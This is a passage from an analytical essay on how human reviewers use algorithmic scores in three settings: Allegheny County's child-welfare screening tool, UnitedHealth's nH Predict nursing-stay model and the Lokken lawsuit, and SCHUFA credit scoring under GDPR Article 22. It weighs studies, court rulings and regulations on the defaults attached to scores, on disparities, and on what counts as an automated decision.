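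The 57% figure is well above the overall investigation rate of about 45%, so some staff may have followed false flags, although many of these families probably had fairly high correct scores too. Outside the highest band, staff were also much less likely to notice a score that was too high, which could lead to a needless investigation, than one that was too low, which could leave a child without a visit.

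Among families whom the correct score would have flagged, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the flag itself had little influence. Yet staff investigated 58% of such families before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. Perhaps using the tool made staff take family histories more seriously in every case, including those where it displayed the wrong score, but the study could not test that explanation.

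The fault was also unusually easy to catch. Staff could still read the correct history in the records, so they could spot what the model had missed without having to predict better than it did. Most of the errors were small, and these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Lingwei Cheng, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without the scores. As staff leave, the county may lose the skill that protected families from the fault. Ben Green, who argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight that governments expect of them, could therefore accept these findings as an exception that may not last.

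### Racial disparities with and without the workers

The model does not use race, but it uses records, such as criminal justice history, that are correlated with race. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. They reran the analysis when the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give the revised figures:

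| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The simulated policy investigates every child rated high risk, or 58% of all children. This is a larger share than the county investigated, so part of the wider gap might come from where the simulation sets its threshold. But the disparity remains in the "mandatory" category alone, which included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. If the county had always followed its default, it would have investigated Black families in that category about one and a half times as often as white families. In practice, staff investigated Black children about 1.2 times as often as white children.

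The data do not show whether the staff were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%, but with the corrected data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They add that accuracy here means correctly predicting removal from home, which was not what the workers thought they were deciding.

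The interviews support this. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes a worker who read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who said that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker was asking whether this allegation, about this child, called for a visit. As a claim about prediction, the remark may be wrong, since an old prison sentence can help a model to identify families at risk. Old records reflect past policing as well as past conduct, so giving them less weight would tend to reduce the racial gap even if nobody intended it.

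In further interviews summarised by Allegheny County DHS, Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners built a causal story from the details of the call and then decided whether to rely on the score. Staff did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different entries to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Requiring a written justification can therefore deter staff from disagreeing with the tool, even where supervisors override it often.

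Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports a similar pattern in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. They did not object to algorithms in principle. Their explanations could be sound or could be rationalisations, since a worker who always finds that the model lacks context will never learn anything from it.

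### The argument over the default

The county's main argument is that screeners used to miss children in danger. Before the tool, they dismissed about one in four of the highest-risk referrals and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, of which only 1% led to a child's removal within two years. Half of the highest-risk children the county investigated entered foster care within two years. Screeners had access to the same records but could not read and combine hundreds of facts for every call. The county set the threshold for mandatory screening to include as many as possible of the children who later suffered fatal or near-fatal injuries.

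An episode in late 2017 strengthens this argument. Understaffed and overwhelmed by calls, screeners sorted reports by how serious the allegations sounded before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. The county thinks supervisors override so many high scores because many of the children are older and the allegations don't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. But hospital records show that such children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. On this view, supervisors are setting aside a real danger. The county has considered a stronger default, and says that the existing defaults have produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

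Its other argument, consistency, has less support. The first independent evaluation, from Stanford University, found no evidence that individual screeners became more consistent, although it followed only 11 of them and could have detected only a very large change. It also found that staff identified more children who needed help without investigating more families overall. The second evaluation, which Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises, found that staff investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk children, and that removals fell. However, it compared periods before and during the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies in between. Neither evaluation separates the effect of the default from the effect of the score.

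Critics say the model predicts what the child welfare system will do to a family, not what will happen to the child. If the system removes some children too readily, the model will learn to treat similar children as high risk. The developers answer that judges order removals after hearing lawyers for every side, and that the scores also track hospital visits, which the system does not control. In their check of the second version, children with high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury. The odds ratio was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children. The score is a weaker signal of harm for the group it flags more often, which is a reason not to apply the same default to everyone without exception.

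Others object to the data. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which scholars argue that agencies already watch some families too closely, and that predictions from tools such as Allegheny's reflect this excess scrutiny. Parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups made the same complaint, and some would have preferred to give the money spent on such tools to families. The county replies that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps and that using a service does not always raise a family's score. In the first version of the tool, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

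The model uses behavioural health records, so it could count a parent's treatment against her. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website that collects criticism of the department, lists an Associated Press report that the Justice Department had scrutinised the tool. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, says a federal disability discrimination inquiry has been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. An open inquiry is not evidence of discrimination, but a serious question about the model's inputs remains unanswered.

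### A trial without a default

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The tool gave staff a score from 1 to 20 but no default. Teams of about five social workers read each report aloud, consulted the score if they wished, and had to agree on whether to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to have its scores available or hidden, and the assignment also applied to any later reports. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

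Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

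Even if teams did not simply follow the score, their notes suggest that it saved them from searching through family histories and led them to discuss what had changed at home. A history-based score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the team has to decide how much good another visit would do. A sixth visit to a high-risk family may achieve little, while one visit to a family with a moderate score and a new, violent partner in the house might prevent an injury. A default that turns high risk directly into an investigation excludes the likely benefit of a visit from the decision until someone overrides the default.

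Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had required teams to investigate above a certain score. They conclude that teams with discretion probably did better, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. Discretion evidently does not always help, since most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than an algorithm when they departed from it. The Colorado teams had advantages that those judges lacked. Staff had important information that the model did not use, namely the current allegation. They also knew what kinds of facts the model used, and they had to persuade each other.

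This trial is the best evidence about such tools, but it tests the effect of showing a score, not the effect of attaching a default to it, and nobody tested the forced threshold on real families. Only 3.6% of the children were recorded as Black, so the trial provides little evidence about the disparity that matters most in Allegheny County. The trial also belongs to a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers.

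### The tool since these studies

The county has replaced the version that De-Arteaga and Cheng studied. A third version was in use by July 2019, and Allegheny County DHS's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting professional judgement. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This is looser than the developers' description, since the model was trained to predict court-ordered removal. A supervisor who took the page's wording literally would misunderstand the score.

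In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers find that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and removals. According to the county, an earlier draft reported that the investigation gap among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. This is compatible with the work of Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, not with staff working without it. Staff using the tool can produce less unequal outcomes than either would alone. The county has listed this research among its "independent studies", although two of the developers co-wrote it.

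The largest rule change expanded the low-risk default, under which the county dismisses a report unless a supervisor overrides it. In 2019 this default applied only to households that scored below 11 and had no child under 12, which made up 4% of referrals. It now covers scores up to 12 and children as young as seven. The 61% agreement rate dates from before any low-risk default existed. For the current rules, Allegheny County DHS says only that supervisors override both defaults "regularly".

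## Insurance coverage and the nH Predict length-of-stay model

Allegheny County publishes the defaults attached to its scores, so outsiders can check how often supervisors depart from them. The health insurer UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict, its model for projecting the length of nursing-home stays, is not used to deny coverage. Patients suing the company allege that it used a performance target to make staff follow the model's projections. If this is true, the model limited what staff could do for patients even though no rule required them to follow it.

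The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the lawsuit's account of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. After he spent a month in a nursing facility, his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later the insurer decided he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. Lokken lost his appeal and paid about $150,000 to stay until he died a year later. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover his care after the denial but denies any liability.

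### What the model projects and what Medicare covers

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then projects the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the output covers how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy she may need and what help she will need at home. The company says it uses the model only for skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

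Medicare covers such a stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can receive it only as an inpatient in such a facility. Someone who could have the same therapy at home does not qualify. The model and the legal standard share several facts:

| Fact about the patient | Does nH Predict use it, according to the plaintiffs? | Bearing on coverage |
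|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Yes | Relevant if it creates a daily need for skilled care |
| Physical function | Yes | Relevant as it stands on the day of the review |
| Living situation | Yes | Helps to show whether care at home is practical |
| Age | Yes | Not a criterion in itself |
| How long similar patients stayed | Yes | Not a criterion |
| An illness caught during the stay | No | Relevant if it requires daily skilled care |

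nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stay, but coverage depends on what the individual patient needs now. Even an accurate projection is therefore a poor guide to when a particular patient will be ready to leave. Suppose 100 similar patients need an average of 20 days of care, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of six days. Only about seven of them will need exactly 20 days, and about 47 will need at least one day more. The model's database also records when past patients left, which isn't always when they stopped needing care.

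### The alleged 1% target

The plaintiffs allege that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, whether or not a patient needed more care. The plaintiffs cite reporting by the health news site STAT for both allegations. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says that naviHealth's internal documents contained the 1% target for 2023. UnitedHealth formally denies both allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

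If nH Predict projects a 20-day stay in a skilled nursing facility for a patient with a broken hip, a 1% margin allows 0.2 days, or just under five hours. One extra day would put the patient 5% over. An extra day would break the 1% target for any projection shorter than 100 days, and Medicare covers at most 100 days of such care.

On day 19 Mrs Reed develops pneumonia. Under the target, her care coordinator, the clinician who follows her case, may still read her notes and conclude that she needs another week. But the target compares only her projected stay with her actual stay, so it makes no allowance for the pneumonia. The threat of discipline gives the coordinator a reason to end her stay, much as fear of blame gave Kentucky's judges a reason to detain people, though a conscientious coordinator may accept a reprimand rather than end the stay.

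If the coordinator's managers judge him by the target alone, they are the ones who exclude clinical reasons, because a missed target counts against him equally whether Mrs Reed had pneumonia or he forgot to review her file. The best test of the allegation is how managers handle excuses. The target excluded few clinical reasons if they accepted documented medical need as a reason for missing it. But if they disciplined staff regardless of need, a coordinator who wanted to keep his job had to act as though need did not matter, whatever he wrote in the notes.

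The effect also depends on whether the target applied to each patient or to an average, which the plaintiffs' description leaves unclear. If it applied to an average, a coordinator with 30 patients like Mrs Reed would have 600 projected days and could exceed that total by six. He could give her seven more days if another patient left a day early. Her pneumonia could then affect his decision, but he would have to weigh it against other patients' needs, which have no bearing on whether Medicare covers her.

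An average target is easier to defend for a very large group, because long and short stays should roughly cancel out if the model is accurate. With the spread assumed above, a coordinator's 30 patients would average within 1% of the projection by chance only about one time in seven. A group would need about 3,500 patients to average within 1% in 95% of cases. A company could reasonably use such a figure to check whether its projections are accurate overall. If it held one coordinator to the same figure, it would mostly be penalizing him for bad luck, unless he ended stays to meet it.

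UnitedHealth also has a legitimate interest in the length of stays. It points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs, and that regulators expect plans to reduce unnecessary care. A target could discourage coordinators from letting stays run longer than necessary. But if stays end on the projected day because of the target, the projections will look accurate in the records, and nobody will be able to tell from those records how many patients left too soon.

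### Who denies coverage

The company says that nH Predict guides planning and does not decide coverage. Thubron, in *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*, quotes its 2023 statement that the tool is "used as a guide" to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The plaintiffs dispute that the tool is used to inform families, alleging that employees refuse to show patients their reports, claiming the information is proprietary.

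In sworn declarations from February 2026, naviHealth managers say that about 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays. These coordinators can approve more care, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. According to the managers, only a medical director can deny coverage, after reviewing the patient's own records against Medicare's criteria.

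This arrangement would protect patients from a coordinator who deferred to the model, provided that the medical director judged each case afresh. But the model can affect coverage before a physician sees the file. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of a patient's need for care, though each coordinator has the final say. Earlier or more frequent reviews give the insurer more chances to make a mistake. If physicians wrongly end coverage in 5% of the cases referred to them, and the mistakes are independent, a patient referred four times faces a risk of about 19%, compared with 5% for a patient referred once.

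A length-of-stay target would add to this effect. A coordinator who approves another week for Mrs Reed will certainly miss the target, but one who refers her case to the medical director may still meet it. The director could then deny coverage in good faith, without looking at the projection, but the case would never have reached him if the coordinator had been free to approve it.

Physicians may also have seen the projections in some cases. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice-president, states in a declaration that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group cites her declaration in telling the court that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny such requests. Druga states that physicians apply Medicare's criteria and that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care, but she doesn't say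 what physicians did with the reports before May 2023.

### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs say the company knows that the model has a "90% error rate". They base this figure on their belief that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that number comes from a study of a different market, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients across Medicare Advantage appealed about 12% of denied prior authorization requests in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

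The table applies both sets of figures to 100,000 denials. It treats every reversed denial as wrong and every denial upheld on appeal as right.

| | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversals | 180 | 9,600 |
| Denials that nobody appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 97.6% |

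The reversal rate would equal the error rate only if patients who appealed were as likely to be right as those who did not. Patients with strong cases may appeal more often, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But many very sick patients with strong cases may be unable to appeal. Some reversals also result from new documents, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the file the insurer had.

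Even a correct error rate for denials would not measure how often the model is wrong. The model could project Mrs Reed's stay badly and a physician could still approve the right amount of care, or it could be right about the average patient while an insurer misused it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients won about 95% of the appeals over skilled-nursing stays that federal investigators examined, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. Both figures suggest that insurers refuse many people who should have coverage, but the small gap between them gives little reason to blame nH Predict in particular.

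### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The lawsuit began in the federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on who is entitled to benefits and how insurers should decide. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, because he could decide them by comparing the company's conduct with its own policy documents. Those documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of those documents.

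In the Canadian immigration cases, it was enough that an officer had made the decision, but the UnitedHealth documents may also require the decision to have a particular basis. The plaintiffs quote them as promising decisions "based on the appropriateness of care and services and existence of coverage". If a physician ended Mrs Reed's coverage because her projected days had run out, the physician would have made the decision, but not on that basis.

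UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, gave the plaintiffs much of what they had asked for. UnitedHealth must produce documents about how the model works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, along with records of its AI Review Board's oversight. The company does not have to disclose the model's data, rules or source code.

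The order also covers performance reviews, pay and discipline. UnitedHealth had offered the criteria for assessing medical directors, and documents showing that it did not pay them according to how many requests they denied. It objected to providing the coordinators' performance measures because coordinators cannot deny coverage, but Elkins ordered it to produce them. Those measures matter because a length-of-stay target could affect coverage through coordinators even if no physician's pay depended on denials. Discipline may be hard to trace, though, because a company personnel manager said that employees' files exclude managers' notes and generally do not explain why someone lost a job.

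Elkins cited a 2024 report in which US Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding does not isolate the model's effect. In the same year, naviHealth also took over reviews at rehabilitation hospitals, where, according to Druga, it does not use nH Predict. Elkins left the question of whether the model determines coverage for later in the case.

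No later ruling has answered that question. In the most recent dispute, the patients argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that they overpaid for their policies because they paid for a review of claims that they did not receive. On this theory, a patient who was promised human judgement and did not get it lost money, even if a physician would also have refused the claim. UnitedHealth wants to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed the company to add that defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients and set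 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial, but she has since invited the parties to propose later dates.

### What the rules require of the reviewer

Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Medscape reports that insurers may not rely on an algorithm in place of those circumstances. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a case before the insurer denies care as unnecessary.

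In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance applying these rules to length-of-stay models. An insurer may use a model to help predict how long a patient will stay, but before ending coverage it must reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the conditions for that level of care. The reviewer may therefore use the projection to help decide when to review Mrs Reed's case again, but on day 20 must consider whether her pneumonia changes the result.

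California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar limits to health plans that the state regulates. An AI tool may not base its determination solely on data about a group, and it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring a medical director who denies a claim as medically unnecessary to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A physician who approved every suggested denial unread would break both laws, but the signature alone would not reveal it.

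Neither state law would ordinarily have helped Lokken, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The federal rules took effect too late to cover his 2022 denial, and the lawsuit will not directly decide whether UnitedHealth has complied with them since, because the surviving claims concern its contracts. These rules also apply mainly to the decision to deny coverage. A coordinator who refers Mrs Reed to a physician because he fears missing a target has not denied her anything, and the physician may review her notes as the rules require. A regulator who inspected only the denial would find a qualified reviewer and an individual assessment. The regulator would learn about the target only by asking how the insurer evaluates its coordinators.

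## The SCHUFA credit score and decisions that draw strongly on it

UnitedHealth Group owns both the model and the business that reviews nursing-home stays, so patients know which company to sue. In consumer lending, however, one company usually calculates a score and another decides whether to lend, and a rejected applicant may find that neither will explain the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result.

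### A refusal that nobody would explain

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

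OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who refused to act. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covered SCHUFA's scoring.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her own point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle her to "meaningful information about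 the logic involved".

The word "solely" had long worried lawyers, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If a bank employee signed OQ's refusal, the bank could say a person had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision either. Even if the refusal counted as fully automated, OQ would have learned little, because a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

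### How a score became a decision

The CJEU closed this gap by applying the conditions in Article 22 to the score instead of the refusal. The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure" that significantly affects someone, so the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the score. The scoring was plainly automated. The remaining condition was a significant effect on OQ, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

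The Court also argued that treating scoring as only a preparatory step would undermine the purpose of Article 22, because companies could avoid the prohibition by dividing the work between them. Reading "decision" broadly puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. Ruth Boardman, a privacy lawyer, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligations fall on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender".

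Under this reasoning, a bank gains much less by putting an employee at the end of the process. The employee cannot make the scoring less automated, and her conduct matters only because it affects how much the score influences the outcome. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, observes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same calculation would not have been a decision if banks had ignored SCHUFA's scores.

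The Court had reason to hold SCHUFA responsible, even though SCHUFA does not order anyone to refuse a loan. The Court was assigning duties to explain and to provide safeguards, and the bank could not have met the duty to explain alone. A low score still gets its force from the bank's lending policy, just as a risk rating gets its force from a department's instruction.

The ruling had serious consequences for SCHUFA, because scoring covered by Article 22 is unlawful unless an exception applies. The only German statute that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring regulates the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it covered producing them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that if the statute proved incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of Article 22's prohibition.

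### Exclusion, weight and three banks

The judgment describes a lender's reliance on the score in several ways that are not equivalent. The test in the formal ruling is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the reasoning also refers to a score that "plays a determining role" and to refusal in almost all cases. A lender may give a score more weight than any other single fact and still often decide against it. The word "determinative" raised a similar problem in Eric Loomis's case.

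Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of three banks. The first always refuses them. The second refuses 95% after an officer reviews the file, and the third gives the score great weight but lets other facts outweigh it. The table includes two versions of the second bank and adds invented figures for what officers would have done without the score. It assumes that a low score never helps an applicant.

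| Bank | Refusals with the score | Refusals without the score | Refusals due to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Refuses 95%, with few other grounds for refusal | 950 | 400 | 550 |
| Refuses 95%, usually with other sufficient grounds | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| Gives the score great but defeasible weight | 700 | 400 | 300 |

The first bank draws strongly on the score under any interpretation of that phrase. Ms Kern, an invented applicant, wants to borrow €5,000 and has €40,000 in savings. If the bank refuses her because its policy makes a low score final, the policy works as an exclusionary reason. A copy of the policy would prove this, and so would software that ends an application when the score falls below the cut-off. Without such evidence, a record of refusing every low-scoring applicant shows exclusion only if some of them had facts in their favour as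 strong as Ms Kern's savings.

The CJEU relied on a finding that low scores *led to* refusals in "almost all cases", which a 95% refusal rate alone doesn't show. In the third row, low incomes and existing debts would have led to nearly all the refusals anyway. ICE officers likewise seem to have followed most recommendations to detain because they favoured detention. To find out how much the score matters, the second bank could hide it from officers in a random half of the applications and compare refusal rates. The reasons for its 50 approvals would help too. If officers approved only people whose SCHUFA records contained errors, they were correcting inaccurate scores and might still refuse everyone whose low score was accurate.

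The third bank weighs the score as Ben weighs a recommendation, so Ms Kern's savings can outweigh it. In ordinary English, this bank draws strongly on the score. But it refuses only 700 of every 1,000 low scorers, and it would have refused 400 of those 700 without the score, so a court could reasonably find that the score did not play a determining role. The answer also depends on who applies. If only 20 of every 1,000 low scorers had enough in their favour to outweigh the score, the bank would refuse 98% of them without changing how it reasons, and it would be much more likely to meet the test.

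The test thus appears to depend on how much difference a score makes, regardless of the lender's attitude to it. A lender that excludes everything except the score will meet the test, but so may one that weighs the score against other evidence. This makes the European test wider than the English rule against fettering, which allows an official to give a policy great weight if something could still outweigh it. The lender's attitude still matters to Ms Kern because it determines what she should do next. At the third bank she can send proof of her savings, but at the first she has to get the score changed, and for that she needs an explanation from SCHUFA.

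The judgment also leaves some doubt about whether a court should examine a bank's general practice or the individual refusal. A bank that nearly always refuses low scorers might have refused one of them because he had no income. The finding about "almost all cases" concerned general practice. General practice seems the better basis for deciding whether an explanation is due, because an applicant who had to prove that the score caused his own refusal would need the explanation to establish his right to it.

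### What the agency can know

Critics can object to the CJEU's test because a credit agency may not know how its customers use a score. It might send the same score to a bank that applies a strict cut-off, a landlord who glances at it and a telephone company that weighs it against a deposit. Under the test, calculating the score is a decision when the bank uses it but perhaps not when the landlord does. But the agency has to know whether its scoring is lawful before any of them has acted.

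An agency could partly address its lack of knowledge by requiring customers to report whether their software applies a cut-off and what share of low scorers they refuse. It sells scores for use in decisions about contracts, so heavy reliance on them should not surprise it. A rule that excused agencies for not knowing would also give them a reason not to ask. But customers might describe their practice inaccurately, and a bank that wants to keep its cut-off has a reason to claim that it weighs all the relevant factors.

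The objection is stronger against the prohibition than against the duty to explain. An agency that is unsure how a landlord uses its scores can explain them to everyone, with little wasted effort if it had no duty to. The prohibition is harder to comply with because, unless an exception applies, the agency must stop scoring people for customers who rely heavily on the result, even if it cannot tell which customers those are. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by authorising scoring directly and attaching safeguards.

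The problem extends beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that help prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. By this reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants might be making decisions about them if employers interview only the ten it ranks highest. Such a company may know even less than a credit agency about how customers use its product. A public authority that runs its own model doesn't have that excuse, because it can compare the scores with its staff's decisions, as Allegheny County does.

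### The explanation owed to the applicant

The 2023 judgment did not settle how much an agency must explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. The CJEU took up that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract because an automated check by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the contract would have cost only €10 a month and that CK's credit score was good.

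On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The central requirement, quoted in the datenschutz notizen blog post *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough, because it would not tell CK how the company reached a negative result about her.

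A credit agency in the EU can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company making this claim must submit the information to an authority or court, which then balances the interests involved. Some information may still stay secret, but the company does not decide which. The Wisconsin court in Loomis's case, by contrast, accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS formula.

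An agency could usefully explain to CK which facts lowered her result and how the result would have differed without them. If one of those facts was someone else's debt, she could correct it. But even with a full account of the agency's calculation, she wouldn't know how the phone operator had used the result. She would also need to know whether the operator had a cut-off and whether it had ever accepted someone below it.

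A conscientious lender needs some of the same information. An officer who notices late payments in a file has to know whether the score already reflects them, as does an officer who knows about missed hearings. A bank that relies heavily on the score in good faith can still give it the wrong weight if the bank doesn't know what went into it.

### Changes proposed to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws that would change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Decisions would still need a permitted basis. But the CJEU relied on the prohibition when it held that people need not object before Article 22 protects them, so replacing the prohibition could lead companies to challenge that holding.

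Governments in the Council of the EU, which has to agree the law with the European Parliament, resisted the change to Article 22's structure. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to have dropped it. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the next compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. That compromise also clarified the contract exception in a recital, a passage in the preamble that guides how courts read a law. Under the recital, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

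Under this clarification, an online bank could argue that it needs automated decisions to offer loans within minutes, even though its staff could assess the same applications in a week. The applicant would still have a right to human intervention afterwards. More disputes would then be about whether the person reconsidering a refusal can really change it, and fewer about whether the original refusal was automated.

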